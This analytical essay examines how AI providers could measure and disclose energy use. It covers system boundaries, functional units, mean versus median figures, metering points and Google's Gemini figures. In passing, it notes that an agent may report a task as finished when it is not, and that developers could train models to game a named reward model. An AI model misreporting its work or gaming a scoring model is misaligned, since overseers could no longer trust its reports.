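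The system boundary covers whatever is required to provide the function, so it depends on the functional unit. If the unit is an answer from a public chatbot, the boundary includes the router and safety models, because the service does not produce answers without them. If the unit is 500 generated tokens, an analyst could count only the main model. Google's study of the Gemini app used the wider boundary. This also seems right for a disclosure, since the router and safety models usually run on machines that the provider or its host can meter.

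AI agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. An agent works through a task by repeatedly calling a model, using a tool and reading the result. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes sessions that alternate between bursts of work on GPUs and tool use, such as running software tests, on ordinary processors. The GPUs may sit idle while the tools run. L.1801's only guidance on agents is a note that assessments may become very complex, especially with several agents.

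*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula for the energy of one task:

energy = (model calls + tool calls × tool weight) × energy of one model call.

The weight is low for simple arithmetic or a database lookup, and high for compiling code, rendering graphics or searching a very large collection. The paper gives no numerical weights because setting them would require measurements that do not yet exist. For a task with 20 model calls at 0.5 watt-hours each and 10 tool calls, a weight of 0.1 would give a total of 10.5 watt-hours, and a weight of 2 would give 20. Leaving tools outside the boundary would give 10 watt-hours in both cases, understating the first total by about 5% and the second by 50%.

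Even the best-known estimates for agents omit the electricity that tools use on other machines. Bahi gives 150 watt-hours for one task delegated to a coding agent, about 440 times the figure for a short chat answer. The underlying analyses multiplied token counts by an assumed energy per token, so they could not include this electricity.

It also matters who runs the tool. A tool may run on the provider's servers, on a programmer's laptop, or at a search company, and L.1801 does not distinguish between these cases. Tools on the provider's servers should count, because the provider can measure and reduce their use. A search engine's electricity is harder to include. The last figure Google published for a web search, cited by Bahi, was 0.3 watt-hours in 2009. At that rate, thirty searches would use 9 watt-hours, almost as much as the 20 model calls in the example. But the provider cannot measure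 this electricity, and the search company may have to report it too. Disclosing the number of outside searches would at least let readers know that some electricity was left out.

### Storage, networks and the user's device

L.1801 is clearer about data storage. Analysts must assign storage impacts to the stage in which the storage takes place, so training data belongs to production and saved chats belong to use. They divide shared storage by volume. The standard does not specify which copies count or for how long, and a provider may keep old versions of a model, rejected training data and years of conversations. If these filled 10,000 hard disks drawing 8 watts each, they would use about 700 MWh a year. That is small compared with the energy a large service uses for inference, but the provider can easily meter it, and leaving it out would use up part of any allowance the provider had for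 omissions.

For networks, the standard covers end-to-end data transmission in every stage. Its annex on open models also calls for including the network energy of every download. In practice, however, Google left external networks out of its figure, and so does EcoLogits, a tool for estimating the footprint of generative AI, according to the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026).

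There is a good case for leaving public networks out of a provider's energy total while including the links inside and between its data centres. A provider cannot meter the networks its users depend on, so it would have to multiply its traffic by an average energy use per gigabyte. ETSI warns that older averages tend to be too high because traffic grows so fast. The result would therefore depend more on the age of the average than on anything the provider did. A few kilobytes of text also place a much smaller load on a network than a video does.

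The two standards differ most on the user's device. L.1410 names personal computers among the hardware to consider for a service. L.1801 calls for device data only if the analyst decides that the device is inside the boundary. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.5 watt-hours in the minute it takes to read an answer, more than the 0.34 watt-hours Bahi gives for producing a short answer. Including laptops could therefore more than double the figure per answer. It would also make a model look worse if its users preferred laptops to phones.

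It makes little sense to hold a provider responsible for the energy a device uses while its user reads. But when a model runs on the phone itself, the phone's electricity is the energy of inference. L.1801 provides for this by listing the number of devices, their power draw and their active time as data to collect. A law that excluded all "user devices" would let a provider reduce its reported energy by moving computation from its data centres to its customers' phones.

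### Failed training runs and synthetic data

*Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that published training figures often cover only the final run. The production stage in L.1801 also includes early proofs of concept, the choice of algorithms and testing, so the small trial runs that a developer uses to choose a design should count.

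It does not mention abandoned runs. If a provider trains a large model for two months, then starts again with a different design, an analyst could count the failed run as part of developing the model that eventually reached the market, or as the development of a different AI system that never had any users. On the second reading, no product's figure would include the energy. A law could prevent this by requiring providers to report all the energy they used for training and development that year, including energy used in abandoned runs. How to divide a failed run's energy among later models is a separate problem.

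Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces to train another. Fernandez and colleagues list it among the extra stages in modern development, along with reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. L.1801 counts acquiring and preparing data as part of production, which is most naturally read as including the electricity used to generate synthetic data. The model that generated the data also had to be trained, and the standard calls for including a share of that impact, based on estimates of how much people use the models derived from it.

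The amounts can be substantial. One estimate in Bahi's database puts generation at 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens of synthetic data would take 1,950 MWh, nearly a quarter of the 8,400 MWh for the final training run in the earlier example of a chatbot provider. (Generating text in bulk is probably more efficient than serving users, so the real figure could be well below this.)

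A provider that generates synthetic training data with its own older model can meter the electricity used. If it buys the data or uses a competitor's service instead, it has only a bill and a token count. The competitor would report the same electricity as inference, so if the provider also included it in the new model's figure, a regulator that added up both companies' figures would count it twice. Leaving it out would make a model trained mainly on purchased synthetic data appear to have taken less energy to develop than it did.

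### The case for a wide boundary and the case for a narrow one

Disclosure needs to cover every stage because developers can move energy use from one stage to another. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which can use substantially more computation for each answer in place of additional specialised training. Developers also do the reverse, using more training to make each answer more efficient. Suppose a provider could use 2,000 MWh of extra training to cut the energy needed for each answer by a fifth. If the model would otherwise use 30,000 MWh for inference, the change saves 6,000 MWh, and total energy use falls by 4,000 MWh. If it would otherwise use only 5,000 MWh, the change saves 1,000 MWh, and total energy use rises by 1,000 MWh. A disclosure limited to inference would show a 20 per cent improvement in both cases.

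A boundary that covers only the largest stage can miss much of the electricity. Fernandez and colleagues cite company reports that inference makes up 70 per cent of AI power use at Meta and 60 per cent at Google, so counting inference alone would miss 30 or 40 per cent. Critics argue that measuring the rest is not worth the trouble because one stage often dominates, but an omission that large is hard to defend as a simplification. For a lightly used model, training may account for nearly all of the electricity.

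The better argument for a narrow boundary is that every activity beyond the provider's own machines adds an estimate, and large estimates can hide real changes. If a provider cut its metered inference energy from 30,000 to 28,500 MWh but also revised its estimate of laptop energy use by 5,000 MWh, the total would mainly reflect the revision. Existing estimates also rarely cover the whole system. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value in Bahi's database, 127 count the accelerators and 112 the rest of the server, but only one fully counts idle capacity. Only seven, from two sources, cover all the operational parts of the system at least approximately, and five state no boundary.

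Fernandez and colleagues answer that analysts can fill gaps with averages and other secondary data. This works well in research, where the aim is a plausible range. But a company legally required to disclose its energy use has an incentive to choose the average that makes that use look lowest, and a regulator would have trouble proving that another average was better.

Counting only the energy use a company controls would give better figures to companies that outsource more. L.1410 considers this approach for support activities and rejects it for that reason. The argument for the approach is that a company can only cut the energy use it can influence. But an AI provider could then move its safety models to a contractor and report a lower total, even though every question still went through the same checks.

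Many of these difficulties come from combining everything into a single number. A provider could instead report electricity metered by itself or its host on one line, and estimates for purchased data and outside tools on separate lines. Readers could then see the broader energy use while distinguishing measurements from estimates. Somebody would still have to decide which activities go on which line.

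### Why the goal of a study is not enough

L.1801 requires the system boundary to be consistent with the study's goal, and allows it to cover all or part of the life cycle. The table shows how much the choice of boundary can change the result for the chatbot provider in the earlier example. It combines the provider's training and inference figures with the storage and synthetic data figures worked out above, and with assumed amounts for helper models and tools.

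| Activity (MWh) | Planning capacity for the main model | Cost of making the model | Whole service, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | – | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Trial and abandoned runs | – | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Synthetic data | – | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Inference by the main model | 30,000 | – | 30,000 |
| Router and safety models | – | – | 1,500 |
| Tools on the provider's servers | – | – | 3,000 |
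| Data storage | – | – | 700 |
| **Total** | **30,000** | **18,750** | **53,950** |

An analyst could defend all three boundaries. The first suits an engineer who has to order servers, the second a researcher who wants to know how much energy a new model takes, and the third someone interested in the provider's overall demand. This flexibility is useful in ordinary LCA because the person who commissions the study usually has a real question and gains nothing from a misleading answer. A company that reports because the law requires it aims instead to comply at little cost and preferably look good, and the standard allows it to describe that goal as a study of the main model's inference.

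The standard's safeguards depend on readers who study the method. Analysts must describe their boundary, justify their cut-offs and declare full or partial compliance, with reasons for any exceptions. A law needs rules that an official can enforce, and allowing partial compliance with justification would suit a legal duty poorly. Much of the text also consists of recommendations, which companies could legally ignore unless the legislator made them obligations. L.1410 excludes comparisons between different organisations' results from its scope, because such comparisons would require exactly equivalent assumptions.

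A more prescriptive standard may follow. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation* describes a draft European standard with a harmonised calculation method for AI systems and services. The standard could settle the boundary if its method lists each of the difficult activities.

A legislator could also state the goal in the law, which would decide several cases. If the goal were to forecast electricity demand, abandoned runs would clearly count, since the grid has to supply them too. If it were to help customers choose between chatbots, safety models would count but abandoned runs might not. Even with the same goal, two honest providers could disagree about whether to include an agent's outside searches or the generation of purchased data, so the law would have to name those activities.

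## Choosing the functional unit for energy figures

The chatbot provider in the last example used 53,950 MWh within its widest boundary. It could publish that total, or divide it by the year's tokens, prompts, sessions or completed tasks. All of these figures would be correct, but the ranking of two models can reverse depending on which figure is used.

### What, how much, how long and how well

A functional unit should specify what the product does, how much of it, for how long and how well. ETSI takes these four elements from an earlier LCA handbook. The printer's unit, one side of A4 in black text, specifies only what and how much. A fuller version would require the text to be legible and to stay legible for, say, ten years. Without a legibility requirement, a printer could score well by printing in faint grey.

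For text generation, L.1801 gives the example of X prompt tokens, Y generated tokens and Z thinking tokens, where an analyst would fill in numbers such as 500, 300 and 2,000. Prompt tokens are the user's question plus any attached material, and thinking tokens are the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Listing thinking tokens separately is useful because thinking can substantially increase energy use. Yang and Armour (2026) metered 86 models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. For the models that could run with thinking on or off, turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average.

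The standard's example functional units are a number of bytes for images and video, and a number of bytes of recorded audio for speech recognition. None of the examples specifies quality, though ETSI says in a note that analysts should include it, based on the requirements for the system they are assessing. In an annex that checks the examples against the four questions, ETSI treats the number of bytes as covering quality for images, video and speech. This is unconvincing, because a picture of a five-legged dog can take up as many bytes as a picture of a four-legged one, and the size of a recording doesn't show how many words the software got wrong. For text, ETSI concedes that quality is missing and asks whether it would mean that the text is readable, grammatical, interesting or free of invented facts.

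The annex also leaves out duration, because these tasks have no fixed duration. But speed affects energy use, because processing more prompts together is more efficient but makes users wait longer, as Elsworth and colleagues explain. A provider could therefore lower its figure by slowing down its service, unless the unit includes a maximum waiting time.

Specialists use the term "functional unit" loosely. ETSI accepts energy per prompt as a functional unit only if the figure covers the full life cycle. Fernandez and colleagues give an example of full life-cycle accounting in which they take a batch of processed examples and add shares of training, experiments and hardware. Most published per-prompt figures cover inference alone, so in ETSI's terms they are "intensity metrics". Elsworth and colleagues name a machine rather than a service as their functional unit, one AI computer in a data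 centre, but report energy per prompt.

### Energy per token

Energy per token would be easy to report because providers already count tokens for billing, and *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) argues for it as a measure, but it makes a wordy model look efficient. Suppose one model uses 1 watt-hour per thousand tokens and answers a question in 300 tokens, while another uses 0.6 watt-hours per thousand and takes 1,000 tokens to give the same answer. The second uses 40 per cent less energy per token but twice as much for the whole answer, 0.6 watt-hours against 0.3.

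*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites tests in which one reasoning model used 3.3 times as many tokens as another of the same size and similar accuracy. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence may count as more tokens in one model than in another.

Even between two versions of one model, the version that uses less energy per token can use more per task. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 29 tasks, such as fixing bugs and querying databases. They compared versions that store most parameters in 4 bits with versions that use 8. The 4-bit versions used 6 to 16 per cent less energy per token on average. On one task, a summary of sales data, the 4-bit version used 14 per cent less energy per token but needed 59 per cent more tokens, and used 29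 per cent more energy overall. In the worst case, it used 3.5 times as much energy as the 8-bit version. The extra tokens came from malformed tool calls, reruns of tests that had already passed, and wrong answers.

Requiring providers to report token counts instead of energy would not solve the problem. When Yang and Armour ranked models by the number of tokens they generated, 18 to 24 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order for energy use. Two models with nearly identical token counts differed 23-fold in energy use.

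According to *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as industrial production, token output is comparable only at fixed quality and service targets. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, built such targets into the functional unit. They count an answer's tokens only if the answer has a high enough quality score, its first token arrives within a second, and each later token takes at most 200 milliseconds. They divide all emissions by the number of qualifying tokens, so every answer that misses a target raises the emissions per token.

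The model with the lowest emissions per qualifying token depended on the quality threshold. At a low threshold, it was the smallest of three Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters. At the highest threshold, it was the 32-billion-parameter model, and the smallest emitted over 1.8 times as much per qualifying token. The quality scores came from a reward model. A law that used this method would have to name a particular reward model, and developers could then train their models to score well on it.

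### Energy per prompt

Users see prompts rather than tokens, so energy per prompt is easier to understand. However, it varies widely, because a prompt can be a greeting or an instruction to rewrite a large program. In the *TokWatt* database, Bahi gives a separate reference value for each kind of task, after adjusting published estimates to a common boundary as far as possible.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
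|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 |

The example day in the database's calculator consists of twenty short answers (6.8 Wh), three reasoning answers (14.1 Wh), one chat over a long document (2.9 Wh), two images (2.4 Wh) and one task for a coding agent (150 Wh). The total is 176 Wh, with a range of 70 to 444 Wh. The agent task is one of 27 requests but uses 85 per cent of the energy. Without it, the average per request would fall from 6.5 Wh to 1 Wh, although no model had become more efficient.

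Bahi calls the values for agents the least certain in the database. They come from the usage logs of two people, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather. The 150 Wh figure is based on a single estimate, and the reference value for a whole session is based on two, 41 and 600 Wh.

Much of the uncertainty comes from rereading. At every step, an agent sends the model a growing record of its work so far. Providers cache intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the whole record again, but none discloses how much energy it takes to read the cache. Hausfather tried values from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy for fresh input. If an agent calls its model 50 times and rereads 100,000 tokens each time, the rereading alone would take between about 20 and 490 Wh across that range, using Couch's estimate of 390 Wh per million tokens of fresh input.

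Direct measurements exist for small models. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 Wh for a failed attempt by a small open model at SWE-Bench Verified, a test made up of real software bugs. That is a fiftieth of Bahi's value, even though an attempt could involve 50 to 60 model calls. The two figures are compatible because commercial coding agents do different work and probably use much larger models. "One agent task" therefore seems too vague a unit for a legal disclosure.

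### Energy per completed task

The small model in that test fixed only 18.8 per cent of the bugs. If its successful attempts used about as much energy as its failures, each fixed bug took about 16 Wh. A figure per attempt would hide this, so Abkin and colleagues charge failed attempts to the successful ones:

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p) / p,

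where p is the share of attempts that succeed. At a success rate of one half, each completed task carries the energy of one failed attempt. At one quarter, it carries three.

*Token Arena* does much the same for questions with a correct answer. It multiplies the energy per token by the number of tokens used and divides by the share of answers that are correct, so using more tokens or making more errors raises the figure. In Yang and Armour's tests, the accelerators running models that scored above 80 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware.

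Energy per correct answer can favour a poor model. A model that uses 1 Wh per question and gets 90 per cent right uses about 1.1 Wh per correct answer. One that uses 0.4 Wh per question and gets half right uses only 0.8 Wh per correct answer, but few people would want to rely on it. For this reason, Yang and Armour keep score and energy as separate figures.

The larger obstacle to using energy per completed task in a disclosure law is that somebody has to check the answers. Researchers can do this with fixed test tasks, but in a live service nobody knows how many of a day's answers were right, and an agent may report that it has finished when it has not. The unit is therefore good for comparing models on a test but poor for reporting a year of actual use.

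### Sessions and annual totals

A session groups all the prompts in one conversation or piece of work. A per-session figure includes the growing energy used to reprocess earlier text, which a figure for an isolated prompt would miss, but it doesn't show how long the session was. The provider also decides when a session ends. If a user returns to a chat the next morning, counting the chat as two sessions instead of one halves its average energy per session.

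A provider could avoid all these definitions by reporting only the model's total energy use for the year. Grid planners and governments can use this total, and a provider can't easily make it look better by redefining a prompt. But it doesn't measure efficiency. The 30,000 MWh that the main model in the earlier example used for inference could represent 60 billion answers at 0.5 Wh each or 6 billion at 5 Wh.

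Publishing the number of prompts alongside total energy use would largely solve this, since anyone could then calculate the average energy per prompt. Separate totals and counts for chat, reasoning and agents would be better still, because otherwise a shift towards agents would look like a loss of efficiency.

### Mean or median

Dividing total energy by the number of prompts gives the mean energy per prompt. The best-known company figure, Google's 0.24 Wh, is supposed to be a median, the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use. The two can differ greatly when a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. In Bahi's example day, the median is 0.34 Wh per request and the mean is 6.5 Wh.

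Google's figure is not a true median either, because Elsworth and colleagues did not measure prompts one by one. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model that serves the Gemini app and ranked the models by this average. They then counted prompts up the ranking until they reached the halfway point, and reported the average of the model that served the prompt there. Here is how this would work for an invented service with three models:

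| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.24 |
| Large | 15% | 3.00 |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the service would report 0.24 Wh, although the mean is 0.59 Wh. If the large model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to 1.04 Wh and the reported figure would not change. If the service instead moved 6 per cent of all prompts from the medium model to the small one, the reported figure would drop to 0.10 Wh, while the mean would fall by just over 1 per cent.

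This makes trends hard to interpret. Google's figure for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to model improvements. Readers cannot tell how much of it came from a switch to a model that uses less energy at the median prompt.

Google chose the median because small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and these groups vary a lot over time. Some of these prompts involve many tokens, while others go to models whose machines are not very busy. Elsworth and colleagues argue that a mean would therefore misrepresent the typical user's impact. That is a fair argument for users who wonder about an ordinary question, but anyone who wants total energy use needs the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. The outliers count toward that total, and if they make the mean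 jump from one month to the next, average energy use per prompt really has changed.

### How far a typical figure can mislead

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated the size of the error for a large customer. They simulated six kinds of requests, from general chat to deep problem solving, with many short requests and a few very long ones. They calculated how long servers with Nvidia H200 chips would take to process each request, using four model designs based on open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They then multiplied that time by the servers' power, the PUE and a factor of 1.31 to account for uneven demand, networking and spare machines.

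The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the figures companies have published, but the mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as much. The 10 per cent of requests that used the most energy accounted for 58 per cent of the total. Mean energy ranged from 0.26 Wh for general chat to 5.5 Wh for deep problem solving.

Garland and Heneghan then applied the results to an Australian university with 20,000 students and included the extra model calls that agents make. The last two columns of the table show what the university would get if it used a single figure per request.

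| Scenario | Messages (millions) | Model calls (millions) | Modelled use (MWh) | Median × messages (MWh) | Mean × calls (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, use as observed | 17.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 15.4 |
| 2026, university promotes AI | 32.1 | 44.2 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| 2030, heavy use of agents | 64.6 | 140.2 | 287.4 | 19.2 | 111.7 |

If the university multiplied the median by the number of visible messages, it would miss about 70 per cent of its electricity use in the first scenario and 93 per cent in the last. Even multiplying the mean by all model calls gives only 39 per cent of the 2030 total, because this mean comes from a general mix of requests, while the agents in the scenario send much longer inputs. A mean taken from the university's own requests would give the right total. A provider's overall mean can therefore understate electricity use for a customer whose staff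 use agents more than average, and it goes out of date as habits change.

These results come from a simulation, and the size of the gap between the mean and the median depends on its assumptions. Garland and Heneghan checked their calculated processing speeds against 13 public measurements that they had not used to set up the model, and 12 were within a factor of two. They had no comparable data on how often people make very long requests, which cause the gap. Their median matches the companies' figures, but this doesn't confirm how common those requests are, because they barely affect a median. Even for observed use in 2026, their range is 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, and they describe the 2030 scenario as a stress test. The direction of the error is much more certain than its size, because a few very demanding requests raise the mean far more than the median.

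The study proposes that a provider's disclosure should state at least:

- the functional unit
- the numbers of input and output tokens
- whether the figure is a mean, a median or another statistic
- the model and the class of hardware
- the serving conditions, such as how heavily the machines are used
- which computing equipment and building systems are included
- the PUE and any share of reserve capacity
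- the place and period behind any emissions factor.

This would be a large improvement on the bare "average" of 0.34 Wh that OpenAI has published for ChatGPT. But a provider could complete every item and still publish only a correctly labelled median. The list also omits the number of prompts and answer quality, although Garland and Heneghan say elsewhere that comparisons need to include quality. They separately recommend that providers tell customers the mean energy of each style of query and how many model calls it generates. A university with those two numbers could multiply them by its own query count and would no longer need a typical figure.

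## Metering electricity while a model is in use

A provider calculates the mean electricity use per prompt from a total, which depends heavily on where the meter is. In the tests for *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the accelerators' own sensors missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's electricity.

### Five places to put a meter

Electricity enters a data centre at the utility connection and reaches the computing rooms through an uninterruptible power supply. A power distribution unit, a kind of heavy-duty power strip, then feeds each rack of servers. Inside the server, a power supply converts the current to the low voltage that chips need. Operators can put meters at each of these points, and most accelerators also have a built-in power sensor.

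| Metering point | What the reading covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the accelerator | The chip, its memory and the rest of its circuit board | Processors, main memory, fans, losses in the power supply, the building |
| Server's power supply | Everything in the server | Network switches, separate storage machines, the building |
| Rack | All servers in the rack, usually with their switches | The building; each server's share, unless every outlet has a meter |
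| Room | All computing equipment behind the uninterruptible power supply | Most of the cooling; each customer's share |
| Utility connection | The whole site, including cooling, lighting and offices | Each customer's share |

A meter further from the chip covers more of the electricity but gives less information about which model used it.

The server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* had two Nvidia accelerators and drew 1,406 watts on average while running coding agents. The accelerators drew 785 watts, the two ordinary processors 333 and the main memory 14. The other 274 watts went to fans (about 133), losses in converting the current (about 100) and smaller parts. While an agent's tools ran, the accelerators' draw fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the ordinary processors kept working. A provider that reported only accelerator energy would leave out most of the energy used to run tools.

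A server's meter can also record more energy than a job uses. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of a training method, includes a test of this on two computing clusters. On a machine that several users shared, the server's reading overstated one job's energy use by a factor of about 11, because other people's jobs were running on the other accelerators. Subtracting the machine's idle power did not correct the error. On a machine reserved for a single job, the server used 59 watt-hours, of which the accelerator doing the work used 15. Seven idle accelerators, the processor and the fans used the rest.

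The study therefore reports only accelerator energy. This makes sense for comparing two ways of training on the same chip, but not for a disclosure, because the seven idle accelerators also used electricity. If no job's figure includes that electricity, the figures will add up to less than the total on the electricity bill.

*TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of tools for measuring the power that language models use, describes server and rack readings as coarse. This is a drawback for an engineer who wants to separate the fraction of a second a model spends processing a prompt from the time it spends generating the answer, but it hardly matters for an annual total.

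### How accurate the sensors are

Nvidia's documentation gave the error of its power sensors as plus or minus 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia accelerators and found that the error was closer to 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on a chip that draws 700. They also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100, then the leading accelerators for AI, averaged power over only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so changes in power during the other 75 did not affect the reading. When the load rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error reached 30 per cent. It fell below 5 per cent when they added short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle.

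These faults can ruin a short experiment, but they distort a yearly total much less. Over millions of readings, the periods the sensor skips should be much like those it records, unless the load varies in step with the sensor's sampling. Errors also partly cancel across chips. If each of 10,000 accelerators had an independent error of 5 per cent, the error in their total would be about 0.05 per cent. Yang and colleagues warn that this cancelling isn't guaranteed, and an error common to a whole production batch would remain.

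Low sampling rates have led researchers to run tests for artificially long periods, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents a faster external meter. Many Nvidia accelerators also have a counter that continuously adds up the energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because the ordinary power readings are averaged over a second. A provider could measure a year's energy use by reading the counter on 1 January and 31 December, though it would have to allow for restarts and replaced chips. The software behind *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* records missing readings as missing, not as zero. A disclosure needs the same rule, because thousands of machines will have gaps over a year and every gap entered as zero lowers the total.

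External meters can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes one, on the power supplies of a server with four H100s, that had an error of 0.07 per cent plus 0.04 per cent of its measuring range. A simpler socket meter in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) had a maximum error of 3.5 per cent. That is still much less than the 41 to 45 per cent that accelerator sensors can miss, so a law would improve accuracy more by specifying where to measure than by requiring a very precise meter.

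### Software meters and correction factors

Developers who have no external meter often use a program that adds up readings from a computer's built-in sensors. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared the best-known of these programs, CodeCarbon, with a socket meter costing less than €10 and read by a camera, using 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern of the meter readings but were 20 to 30 per cent too low, because it could not measure the energy used by the power supply, cooling and other parts. A cruder method, multiplying running time by a fixed 300 watts, gave errors between −40 and +40 per cent. It overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones, which drew up to 534 watts.

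If the missing share were always the same, a provider could scale up its chip readings to account for it. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, offer some support for this: on two machines, an external meter's reading rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the accelerator's own reading, plus a constant amount for the rest of the computer. However, *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports average errors of 28 to 44 per cent in predicting a whole system's energy from accelerator readings, for models that ran on several accelerators at once.

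The two results are compatible because a correction can work well for one type of server under a steady load and fail for another machine or another way of running the model. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the whole server used about 1.8 times as much energy as its accelerators. In Google's machines, the accelerators, processors and memory together used about 1.4 times as much as the accelerators alone. A provider that applied the 1.8 ratio to Google's accelerators would overstate the energy use of the active machines by a quarter.

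### How Google metered the Gemini app

Google's August 2025 measurement needed no such corrections because it used readings from the servers' power supplies. Elsworth and colleagues matched models to machines using internal records of the jobs that ran each model, including the small models that route, classify and score prompts. For each machine and hour, they recorded the power drawn by the accelerators and by the host (the processors and memory that feed them), the time the machine was assigned to the model, and how much of that time it was idle.

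Summed over all machines and hours, the energy is

total = machine power × assigned time × PUE

overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)

idle = idle power × idle time

active = total − overhead − idle.

They split the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each drew, then divided every component by the number of prompts in the same period. They measured for at least a day at a time, so prompts still in progress at the start or end made no real difference.

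A hypothetical machine draws 2,400 watts while busy for 45 minutes of an hour and 800 watts while idle for the other 15. It uses 1,800 watt-hours while active and 200 while idle, for a total of 2,000. With a PUE of 1.09, the building's overhead adds 180, bringing the total to 2,180. If the accelerators account for 70 per cent of the machine's active energy, they use 1,260 watt-hours of it and the host uses 540. If the machine answers 9,000 prompts in the hour, each prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, made up of 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the host, 0.02 for idle time and 0.02 for overhead.

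I chose these inputs to reproduce Google's published result for May 2025, which has the same four components. The example also shows why the calculation should include idle time. Suppose demand halves and the machine answers only 4,500 prompts an hour. It is then active for 22.5 minutes and idle for 37.5, and uses 1,526 watt-hours including overhead. The energy per prompt rises from 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours, although the model and the chips have not changed, and a meter that ran only while the machine was active would not record the increase.

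Google can keep idle energy low because it moves models between machines as demand changes. According to Elsworth and colleagues, better use of machines cut the energy of the median prompt by a factor of 1.4 in the year to May 2025. A smaller company that rents a fixed set of machines, sized for its busiest hour, may have a much larger idle component.

The boundary between idle and active depends partly on definition. The server in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* drew 260 watts with no workload, but its operating system and cluster software were still running. An accelerator waiting for an agent's tool to finish could also be counted as either idle or active. In Google's method, this choice affects only the split between idle and active energy, because the total includes all the time a machine is assigned to a model. However, the total would exclude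 machines not assigned to any model, so a company could lower its figure by returning idle machines to a common pool.

### Where the 0.10 comes from

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, to imitate earlier studies that ran a model at full load on test machines. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's announcement of the results, attributes the lower figure to counting only active accelerators. This explanation is incomplete because the narrower figure also uses data only from the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

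The paper gives the components for both sets of data centres, so the two effects can be separated:

| Watt-hours per median prompt, May 2025 | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The 0.17 is the sum of rounded components from Elsworth and colleagues, who do not give the total themselves. Counting only accelerators lowers the figure by a factor of about 1.7, from 0.24 to 0.14 across all data centres and from 0.17 to 0.10 in the efficient ones. Choosing the efficient data centres lowers it by a factor of about 1.4, whether or not the other components are included. Multiplying the two factors gives the 2.4-fold difference between the published figures.

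For Google's average data centre, accelerator readings have to be multiplied by 1.7 to cover the whole service. A reader who knew only the announcement might use 2.4, which would overstate the total by about 40 per cent. Both multipliers apply to the model that served the median prompt, whose mix of components may differ from the app's average. Google treats the efficient data centres' lower energy per prompt as a sign of busier machines, but those data centres might also have received shorter prompts.

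### What Google left out

Google excludes external networks and users' devices because it has no operational control over them. It also excludes the networks inside its data centres because it estimates that they use negligible energy for a text prompt. That is plausible for a few kilobytes of text, but Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google gives no upper limit for this energy.

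The study also excludes training and data storage because it covers only serving prompts. That is reasonable as long as readers don't treat 0.24 watt-hours as the total energy an answer requires.

Mytton praises the level of detail and the use of production data, but has several other criticisms:

- The paper does not define "prompt".
- It gives no percentiles, such as the energy of the most demanding 1 or 10 per cent of prompts, and no figure per token.
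- It covers text prompts only, although people also use the app for images, video and files.
- It covers the Gemini app but not Google's other AI products, such as the AI answers in its search engine or the models it offers to cloud customers.
- Google also uses data centres that other companies run, and the paper does not make clear whether the figures include them.

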